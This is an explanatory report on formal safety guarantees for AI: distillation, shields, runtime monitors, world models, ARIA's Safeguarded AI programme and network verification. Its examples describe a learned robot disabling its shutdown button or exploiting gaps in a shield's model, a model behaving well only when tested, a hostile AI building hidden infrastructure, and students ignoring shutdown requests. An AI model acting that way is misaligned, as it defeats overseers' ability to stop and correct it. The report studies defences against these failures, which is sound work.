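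These bounds add up penalties, but a property such as "never cuts the wire" fails at the first violation. If a robot has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a forbidden action at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in 1,000 steps. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent requires a per-step error rate of about one in 100,000.

The average error rate alone is a poor guide to how often the property fails, because real copying errors are not independent. A network with fixed weights tends to make the same mistake whenever the same situation arises. At the same average error rate, the chance of a violation in a run could be as low as 0.1 per cent, if one run in 1,000 contains all the errors, or as high as 100 per cent, if every run contains exactly one.

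### Compressing an aircraft's decision table

ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft, is a well-studied example of distillation from a symbolic agent. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process and calculated the best action for each state in advance. The resulting table covers 120 million states, each described by the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. For each state, the table scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table is optimal for its model, but this does not prove that it prevents every collision.

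The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores vary smoothly reduced it by a factor of 180, to just over 2 gigabytes, which was still too large for the certified computers on existing aircraft. Modern hardware could easily store it, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a neural network of only 2.4 megabytes to reproduce the scores (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018).

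The network could approximate the table's scores accurately and still choose the wrong advisory, because the best and second-best scores were often close. When Julian and colleagues trained the network to minimise ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turning advisories. They then increased the penalty for errors that could change which advisory came first, which raised the share to 90 to 94 per cent. Over the whole table, the network chose a different advisory in 2.02 per cent of states. It was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks that each handle part of the table.

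In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. The networks also reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often. Copying errors evidently did not make the system worse on average. Julian and colleagues suggest that the networks sometimes do better because they vary smoothly between the table's grid points, whereas the table rounds to the nearest one.

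### Collisions in the compressed system

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines whether the networks could ever allow a collision. It analyzes the closed loop, meaning the networks and the aircraft together over time, under generous assumptions: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed.

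The method works backwards from collisions. It rounds each state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so the networks have a finite number of possible inputs. It divides all the collision states (those where the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and at the same altitude) into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, which proves that the group is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which encounters begin.

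When the search found such a starting point, Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding. If there was no collision, they repeated the search with a finer grid. The first real collision usually took less than a minute to find. They describe four:

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder was in range, but the aircraft was too slow to get clear |
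| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft had already left the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back |
| 964 | 1,198 | The networks kept ordering right turns until the collision |
| 111 | 390 | The networks switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying because there would have been no collision without the system. Average collision rates can hide such cases if the system prevents more collisions than it causes.

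Random testing would probably have missed some of these cases. A batch of 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and usually none when they were at different altitudes. In 150 million random encounters of each kind, no collision occurred at an own speed above 453 feet per second, but the third case in the table has an own speed of 964.

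Bak and Tran proved the system safe when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million groups in about 32 minutes. The proof covers a version that rounds its inputs to grid points and checks for collisions once a second. The original networks could still behave differently between those points.

### Did the table have the same faults?

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results do not show how many of the collisions came from compression. The first collision looks like a limit of the whole design, since a slow aircraft that starts turning at 60,760 feet may not be able to escape, no matter what system chooses the turn. The fourth looks more like an error introduced by compression. The networks changed the direction of the turn just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those bearings are the same direction,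 but the network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of a scale. The other two collisions could have either cause.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the lookup tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the right answer is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the aircraft has to turn. Most states require no turn, so overall accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy in dangerous situations. These tables have about 450 million states in total, so they are probably not the version the networks were trained to copy, which may explain some of the mismatch.

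Boniol and colleagues also tested the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proved for some of the networks. One is that the system orders a turn if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. That property holds in all five tables, but four of the ten fail in at least one. The earlier proofs covered only a few of the networks, so some failures may be in regions that nobody had checked. Even so, a property proved for a distilled network may not hold for the agent it copies. These properties concern single advisories, so the tests don't show whether the tables would also have allowed Bak and Tran's collisions.

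Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without changing any advisory, so anything proved about the compressed version's advisories is also true of the original's. They stored each table as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3. The five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes in total, compared with the 120 that Julian and colleagues had aimed for. However, the diagrams store only the best advisory and omit the scores, which the system needs when there are several intruders.

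Another option is to keep the network and store its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks on the tables of two simplified collision avoidance systems and tested them at every grid point. The points where a network was wrong, at most 3 per cent in the best designs, went into a small correction table that the system checks first. The network and correction table together are correct at every grid point. They are more than ten times smaller than the original table for one system and almost a thousand times smaller for the other. Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point, however, and between grid points the network's output is unchecked. A developer could close this gap by rounding the inputs to grid points first, as with the original table, but would lose the smoothness that may have helped the networks in simulation.

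### A controller designed to be copied

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, built a tolerance for copying errors into their agent before distilling it, which nobody had done for the ACAS Xu table. The agent is a model predictive controller, which at each step uses a model of the system to plan ahead and carries out the first action of the plan. It controls the coolant in a simulated chemical reactor and has to bring the reactor to a steady state without exceeding set limits.

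The planning is slow, so Hertneck and colleagues wanted a network to do it faster. They first changed the controller so that its plans stay inside the limits by a margin that grows the further ahead they extend. They proved that the reactor then stays within its limits and settles close to the steady state even if every action, a coolant flow between 0 and 2, is wrong by up to 0.0051. The guarantee therefore holds for any network whose actions stay that close to the controller's. An earlier design would have tolerated an error of at most 10^−41 in this example, which no network could achieve.

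A small network was trained on 1.6 million of the controller's decisions. It was then tested by letting it control the simulated reactor from random starting states and recording whether the error stayed below 0.0051 for the whole run. These runs include the situations the network itself gets into, so the test avoids the problem that DAgger addresses.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs needed. The probability that the success rate in *n* random runs exceeds the true rate by *a* or more is at most exp(−2*na*²). For an accuracy of 1 percentage point and 99 per cent confidence, this has to be at most 0.01, so

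*n* ≥ ln(100) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,000

Hertneck and colleagues used a statistical bound that limits errors in both directions, which raises the minimum number of test runs to about 26,500. The network would have had to pass all of them to demonstrate a 99 per cent success rate. It passed 99.87 per cent, so they needed more runs. After 34,980 runs, the allowance for chance was 0.87 percentage points, which left a demonstrated success rate of 99 per cent. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the original controller.

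The guarantee does transfer from the symbolic agent to the network, but in a weaker form. Up to 1 per cent of starting states could still lead to failure, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the sample was misleading. The 99 per cent figure applies only to starting states drawn from the same distribution as in the test, so a reactor that usually starts in the bad 1 per cent could usually fail. The test also used the same equations as the proof, so it cannot show whether they describe a real reactor correctly.

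Sampling requires many runs when failures must be very rare. A network would have to pass about 4.6 million runs without a failure to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below one in a million. Using Hoeffding's inequality to show this would take over 2 trillion runs.

The method also suits continuous actions better than discrete ones. A small error in coolant flow has a small effect, but if the scores for turning left and right are almost equal, a small error in the scores can make the agent turn the wrong way, which is a large error. For an agent with discrete actions, the designer would need a margin between the scores of safe and unsafe actions.

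A network can sometimes choose from a range of actions instead of staying close to one. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a symbolic controller that permits such a range. For example, a car following another may always brake, and may accelerate when it is safe. They prove that if the network always chooses a permitted action, the symbolic controller's guarantee carries over for an unlimited time. This is exact refinement, so it does not allow even a 1 per cent failure rate. Showing that a network meets this condition requires a proof covering every relevant input. For a vertical collision avoidance system, verification succeeded in some scenarios and found unsafe regions in others.

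### From a network to a decision tree

Distillation can also run in the other direction. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network by reinforcement learning and then distilled it into a decision tree, which chooses an action by applying a series of simple tests to the state. Trees are much easier to verify than networks. The proof is about the tree, which is what the developer deploys, so errors in copying the network can't invalidate it.

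The VIPER algorithm is a modified version of DAgger. It runs the current tree, uses the network to label each state reached with the right action, and trains a new tree on all the labels collected so far. It weights each state by the difference in value between the best and worst actions there. For the warehouse robot, a choice between two equally short aisles would have almost no weight, while a choice beside the button's wire would have a lot. As a result, VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of those ordinary DAgger produced.

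Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a bouncing ball off the floor. They only needed to show that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. The tree had a perfect score in play, but while attempting the proof they found a starting position from which it lost. After they made the paddle slightly longer, the proof succeeded.

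VIPER needs conditions that many networks don't meet. In Pong, the states were short lists of numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, rather than images. Proving that the decision tree never loses also required the exact rules of the game, which were unavailable for the original Atari version. For a cart balancing a pole, the proof that the pole stays up covered only ten steps and used a linear approximation of the physics.

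### Distilling language models

No existing verified symbolic agent can do what a language model does, so distillation for language models means training one model on the outputs of another, or of a human working with a model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed one such method, called iterated amplification or iterated distillation and amplification.

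*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification and distillation. In the amplification step, a human answers a question with the current model's help, for example by giving it easier parts of the question. In the distillation step, the developer trains the model to imitate the human and model working together. The improved model then helps the human with harder questions, and the process repeats.

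The usual argument for the method's safety is an induction. If the first human is trustworthy, and both amplification and distillation preserve alignment, then every later model is aligned. The premise about distillation is an assumption, and it must hold in every round. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of permanently losing a safety property, the property's probability of surviving 50 rounds would be only 61 per cent. In the overview's version, the human and the current model try to catch such losses by inspecting the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues' experiments showed that the method can learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, but they tested its competence more than whether it preserves alignment.

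Studies of ordinary distillation give reasons to doubt that a network (the student) faithfully copies the network it is trained to imitate (the teacher). *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) found that students often make very different predictions from their teachers, even when both have the same design and the student could match the teacher perfectly. In one image-classification experiment, adding artificial images to the training data brought the student closer to the teacher but made it less accurate on the test. A good test score is therefore not evidence of a faithful copy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that with small data sets, students that matched their teachers more closely also gained more from distillation, but none matched perfectly.

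Distillation can also transfer traits the developer did not intend. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described one such effect, subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a student on the numbers alone. In some cases, the student picked up the preference and named cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models.

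*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The paper studies open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. If the explanation is right, developers may be able to avoid the effect by using a different training method. Otherwise, removing every visible trace of an unwanted trait from the teacher's outputs would not be enough to keep it out of the student.

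Developers have to test separately whether a student has kept its teacher's response to shutdown requests. If one training conversation in 10,000 contains a shutdown request, a student that ignores every such request but otherwise copies its teacher perfectly still agrees with the teacher in 99.99 per cent of conversations.

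## Does a symbolic safeguard keep its guarantee beside a learned component?

A shield is a symbolic safeguard that blocks or replaces a network's unsafe actions while the system runs. Its proven guarantee holds whatever the network's weights or goals, but only if the model of the surroundings and the reading of the current state are correct.

### How to compute a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

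The developer first writes an abstract model of the tank. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2. The model omits energy use because the safety rules don't mention it. It must be conservative, meaning it allows everything the real tank can do, though it may allow more.

A program then combines the model and the rules into a game. The controller chooses the valve setting, and the environment chooses any flow the model permits. The program starts with the set of states in which no rule has been broken. It removes the states where every available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until none are left to remove. From any remaining state, the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule. The tank's game has 602 states, and most of them are safe.

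While the system runs, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to another safe state. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow would fill the tank from 94 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away before the valve could open again. Neither action breaks a rule immediately, so checking only the current water level would not detect the danger.

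The shield can give the network a list of allowed actions or replace a bad action after the network has chosen it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when some environment that fits the model could then cause a rule violation whatever the agent did next.

In one experiment, a network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but never crashed with one. The shield took two seconds to compute. The amount of computation depends on the size of the abstract model and the rules, not on the size of the network.

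*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) verifies shields for systems with over 800 dimensions. Each shield consists of simple linear controllers that take over when the network's next action could take the system out of the region where they can keep it safe. The guarantee covers linear systems with bounded noise, for a fixed number of steps. Earlier researchers had distilled such backup controllers from the network, but Xiong and Jagannathan found that this often failed when the network had complex objectives.

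### What the guarantee covers

A shield for the warehouse robot could block commands that would cut the button's wire and also replace every action with shutdown once the supervisor presses the button. The shutdown rule would enforce the first of Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility even if the network had learned a bad goal.

But the proof covers only what the model describes. If the model includes the cutting tool but leaves out the wheels, the robot can still break the wire by driving over it. Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their game, in which the controller wins as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. A rule can therefore be broken only after the environment has departed from the model, and from then on the shield's guarantee no longer holds.

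The training objective still matters when a shield is in place, because the shield's model may have gaps. If the robot isn't rewarded for being shut down, it gets more reward without a working off switch. If the shield blocks only the cutting tool, the robot gains just as much by breaking the wire with its wheels, and training will reinforce this if the robot ever tries it. A network with no incentive to break the wire would find such gaps much less often.

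Shields do not guarantee liveness, the property that something good eventually happens, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks*. A shielded robot could therefore wait forever and never cut its wire. Their method takes several trained network controllers, each of which steers towards one place, and searches for an order in which they provably complete a task such as a series of drone deliveries. The proof gives success with probability one, but only for the simulated system and only if disturbances such as wind stay within a set limit. They also ran ground robots to see how conditions missing from the model, such as a slippery floor, affect the result.

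Subtle influence on the button is even harder for a shield to prevent. Someone would have to write a rule about aisles to stop the robot from avoiding its supervisor's desk. Closing the hidden aisle would work, but it would also block legitimate deliveries, because a shield checks only the action, and the robot could take that aisle either to make a delivery or to avoid its supervisor.

### Checking the model while the system runs

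Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train to show how a shield can come directly from a proof. The train is at position *x* with speed *v* and must stop before position *e*. At least once every *T* seconds it chooses between accelerating at rate *A* and braking at rate *B*. It may accelerate only if

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B* ≤ *e*

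The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for *T* seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. The proof is by induction. If the train could stop in time before a decision, it still can afterwards, because braking uses exactly the distance allowed for it and the condition rules out accelerating too late. A network can drive the train in any way, as long as the shield overrides any acceleration that fails the test.

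Suppose the speed is 20 metres per second, both rates are 1 metre per second squared, and *T* is one second. The shield then allows acceleration only if at least 241 metres remain. If wet rails reduce the real braking rate to 0.8, a train that accelerates with exactly 241 metres left overshoots by 55 metres. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this train because it assumes a braking rate of 1.

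Nathan Fulton and André Platzer's 2018 response, justified speculative control, adds a second monitor that compares each observed change with the changes permitted by the model used in the proof. While the observed changes match the model, the agent may take only actions that the proof allows. When they don't, the proof no longer identifies the safe actions, so the agent may try others.

On the wet rails, the monitor would raise the alarm after one second of braking, because the train would be moving at 20.2 metres per second instead of 20. By then the train would need 255 metres to stop and have only 200. Monitoring shows that the guarantee has lapsed, which is useful if there is still time to act, but it cannot undo a decision that relied on the wrong model.

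Feng and colleagues instead start with a cautious estimate and relax it as evidence arrives. If the designer can at first rely on a braking rate of only 0.5, the shield requires 461.5 metres before it allows acceleration. Once measurements support a rate of 0.8, it requires about 296 metres. Their method must never use new knowledge to reclassify a safe state as unsafe.

The resulting guarantee is statistical and assumes a particular form for the unknown quantity and the measurement noise. In the simplest example, the train's response to its controls is linear and does not change over the journey, and the noise has a bell-shaped distribution with a known spread. Rain halfway through the journey would violate the first assumption. Still, a designer can justify a cautious limit on braking more easily than an exact value.

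### Removing the shield after training

A network trained behind a shield does not necessarily learn to act safely without it. Suppose the robot chooses to cut the wire, but the shield makes it deliver a box instead, which earns a reward of 1. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways the learning algorithm can handle this. If it credits the reward to cutting, the robot learns to value cutting as much as delivering, and may cut the wire once the shield is removed. If it penalizes the blocked choice, the robot learns to avoid cutting, but is not guaranteed to avoid it in every situation.

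When the shield gives the network only a list of allowed actions, the network gets no feedback on cutting, so its estimate of that action depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises from other actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, but they argue this from the method and did not measure what happens without the shield.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, report a more encouraging result. Their agents stayed safe in simulated tasks after the researchers switched off a shield that had guided early training. This suggests that a shield can help teach agents to act safely. But once the shield is off, the developer has only test results rather than a proof of safety, and those results provide little evidence about situations in which the shield never had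 to intervene.

### When a network supplies the symbols

Most shielding experiments give the shield perfect information. Alshiekh and colleagues also tested a submarine game, Seaquest, in which the network received only the screen image, while the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the abstract model from a gridworld's code, so users need not write or inspect it. This method can't be applied to a real warehouse, which has no source code. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the dependence on handcrafted symbolic states a major drawback of methods with formal guarantees.

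If the symbols are quantities, the designer can allow for error. Suppose the train's sensors can be wrong by up to 5 metres in position and 0.5 metres per second in speed. The shield must then require 257 metres before it allows acceleration, instead of the 241 it required with perfect sensors. This works only if the designer knows the worst-case error, but developers of networks that estimate distances from camera images usually report the average error on test images.

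Yes-or-no symbols leave no such room, and a network can get them systematically wrong without any sign of trouble in training. Suppose the robot's camera sees two lamps. The shutdown lamp is lit when the supervisor wants the robot to stop (*c*₁ = 1), and the night lamp is lit during night shifts (*c*₂ = 1). A network reads both lamps, and a fixed rule tells the robot to use the left lane when exactly one is lit, or *y* = *c*₁ XOR *c*₂. The developer trains the network only on whether the robot picks the right lane. A network that reads both lamps the wrong way round gets every lane right:

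| True lamps (*c*₁, *c*₂) | Correct lane | Network's reading | Lane from that reading | Result of a new rule, "stop if *c*₁" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | right | 1, 1 | right | stops without a request |
| 0, 1 | left | 1, 0 | left | stops without a request |
| 1, 0 | left | 0, 1 | left | ignores the request |
| 1, 1 | right | 0, 0 | right | ignores the request |

A developer who later adds a shield with the rule "stop if *c*₁" gets the wrong behaviour in all four cases, although the rule is correct and the shield applies it perfectly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Teso and colleagues, 2023) analyses such failures, known as reasoning shortcuts. In its driving example, a network confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car brakes for both, so its decisions are right. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in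 an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

They study several remedies, and the effects are easy to count in the lamp example. In each of the four situations, two readings give the right lane, the true one and its opposite. So 2⁴ = 16 ways to read the lamps fit the training data perfectly, and only one is correct.

| What the developer adds | Ways of reading the lamps that still fit |
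|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| The true lamp values for one of the four situations | 8 |
| A requirement that the lamps can be reconstructed from the reading | 4 |
| A second task whose answer is *c*₁ AND *c*₂ | 4 |
| A separate reader for each lamp, which cannot see the other | 2 |
| Separate readers and the true values for one situation | 1 |

Separate readers help most because they prevent the reading of one lamp from depending on the other. This leaves only the correct reading and its complete reversal, and one labelled situation excludes the reversal. None of these remedies changes lane accuracy, which was already perfect, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell whether they worked.

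The counts do not give the probability of each reading, because some readings may be much easier for networks to learn than others. Thorstad makes a similar objection to counting goals. Even so, a developer has no reason to leave the reading to chance when the shield depends on only a few symbols. Labelling examples of the shutdown lamp directly takes little work, although the network may still make the usual errors on unfamiliar images.

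A later paper, *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), tries to make the network's uncertainty reflect the ambiguity. It combines several networks and trains them to read the symbols differently while still getting the labels right. If half of them classify the shutdown lamp as lit, the combined estimate is 50 per cent, and the shield can stop the robot to be safe. Training them to disagree partly answers Hubinger's worry that networks trained from different starting weights would all fail together, but it does not guarantee that they find every possible misreading.

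### The embedding gap in practice

Reasoning shortcuts are one form of the embedding gap, the mismatch between the meanings in a specification and the numbers a network processes. The gap can also cause mistakes when the network is fine. Suppose a network receives the train's speed on a scale where 1 stands for 50 metres per second. An engineer wants to check that the network never accelerates the train when its speed is above 20 metres per second, but forgets the scaling and checks inputs above 20 instead. No valid input is that large, so a verifier that searches the valid inputs reports success for any network.

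Matthew Daggitt and colleagues designed a language called Vehicle to prevent such errors. The developer writes the specification once, in the problem's own terms, such as metres per second. Vehicle then translates it into a numerical question for a network verifier and a statement that a proof assistant can use to reason about the whole system. Both translations come from the same specification, which prevents an unnoticed mismatch in units.

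This closes the gap where a formula connects the meaning to the input, as with speed. Nobody has a formula for identifying which arrays of pixels show a lit shutdown lamp. For images, the developer has to state a weaker property, such as robustness around each labelled picture, and still depends on the labels to link each picture to its meaning.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The largest proposal of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI, from Dalrymple and colleagues. In it, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the water tank example, these three parts are the flow limits, the rules about levels and the valve, and the program that solves the game. The proposal applies the same structure to systems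 as risky as aircraft or nuclear plants.

The evidence can be a proof that nothing can go wrong, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes correct as the verifier uses more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to be conservative where feasible. They suggest that collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

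Their case against relying on tests is partly historical. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. They add that a test cannot rule out the possibility that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

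The comparison with bridges supports the value of theory more than the need for formal proof, because engineers combined approximate theory with large safety margins and inspections. The argument about systems that recognise tests is stronger, because a shield overrides a deceptive network in the same way as an honest one. However, the shield works only if the deceptive network cannot find an effect that the world model omits.

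### The dispute over world models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build such a model for the real world. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even if they did, he thinks it would be very difficult to get accurate enough data about starting conditions for strong guarantees. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have understood for decades.

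Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that known physics already describes everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. He also argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which would make such designs easy to produce.

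The forecast about proofs has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But making proofs easier to produce does not supply a world model, which was Dickson's main concern.

Commenters then argued at length about whether physics could predict how water freezes. One said that in practice scientists use separate approximations for each application and take many of the numbers from experiments. Another defended the physics but said he probably agreed with the pessimism about formal verification. Much of this exchange seems irrelevant, because a safeguard does not need a complete theory. The train's proof, for example, needs one reliable lower limit on braking. Dickson's objection is strongest where nobody can state such a limit,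 as with the effect of a persuasive message on its reader or of a new molecule on the body.

A further comment makes a more useful distinction, between proving what a program does and proving that it never harms anything else. Its writer thinks the first kind of proof is within reach, even for resistance to many kinds of attack. The second kind is harder because it has to cover every system the program could affect. For example, a series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet, and ruling this out would require a description of every such server. The writer expects the same problem with synthetic DNA to be much harder, because biology is less well understood than software.

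Omohundro clarified that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks, including the hardware that AI runs on. When another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, he agreed that this was a potentially huge problem. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, because a shield protects only against systems that have to act through it.

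Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He welcomes the use of AI to write formally verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. Max Tegmark is more optimistic in *Provably Safe AI*. He describes a toy example in which an automated method turned a network that adds numbers into Python code, which researchers then proved correct for all numbers. He also argues that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, as it forbids the sale of drugs without them.

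Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that safety by specification has fundamental limits. It proves that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Omohundro's point about design applies here too, because a result about the hardest cases does not rule out building systems with easy ones. The result does count against a single verifier for everything.

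### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The main attempt to carry out the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It was also meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified "gatekeeper", whose role would be similar to a shield's.

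The plan has since changed considerably. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the gatekeeper's machine learning, but Dalrymple stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. The money went to the programme's open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

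ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Existing projects could finish, including one on medicine supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 professionals. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

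In the May 2026 revision of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. She cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, such as a crewed helicopter.

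ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of world models. Still, the change moves the programme to the kind of problem for which the MySQL commenter thought proofs were feasible. A proof that a firewall resists a class of attacks can be very valuable, but it doesn't show that an AI system behind a gatekeeper is safe. Ammann keeps the original idea as a later aim, with systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. She also plans monitors that check whether observations still fit the mathematical model, as in justified speculative control. She notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine.

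ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million for the cybersecurity call, with about £2.5 to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. In late 2026, ARIA was accepting further applications but had not announced the first-round winners. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

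## Can the trained network itself be verified?

A neural network verifier analyzes the trained weights before deployment, whereas a shield checks the network's actions while it runs. Given a set of possible inputs and a condition on the output, the verifier tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't.

### How a verifier bounds the output

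Most verifiers are designed for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and 0 otherwise, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. Everything else in such a network is addition and multiplication by weights.

Suppose a network with two ReLUs sets the warehouse robot's speed from a sensor reading *x* between 0 and 2:

*f*(*x*) = relu(*x*) − relu(*x* − 1)

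The specification is that the speed never exceeds 1.5. The actual speed rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A verifier has to prove that the speed stays within the 1.5 limit without trying every reading.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the lowest and highest value of each part. The first ReLU is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the speed is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because they are computed as if the two ReLUs were independent, although both depend on the same *x*.

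Linear bounds are expressed in terms of *x*. Since *x* is never negative here, relu(*x*) equals *x*. The other term, relu(*x* − 1), lies between 0 and *x*/2, so the speed lies between *x*/2 and *x*. This raises the speed's lower bound to 0 but leaves its upper bound at 2.

The verifier can then split the problem at *x* = 1. Below 1, relu(*x* − 1) is 0 and the speed is *x*, which is at most 1. Above 1, the speed is *x* − (*x* − 1), which simplifies to 1. The bounds are therefore 0 and 1, which proves the specification. The proof needs this simplification as well as the split, because interval arithmetic would still give an upper bound of 2 for readings above 1.

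This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. A verifier can often avoid a split by choosing better lines. For example, relu(*x* − 1) is also never less than *x* − 1, so the speed is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 for every reading. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for the best lines by gradient ascent and splits when they don't settle the question.

### Why the worst case is hard

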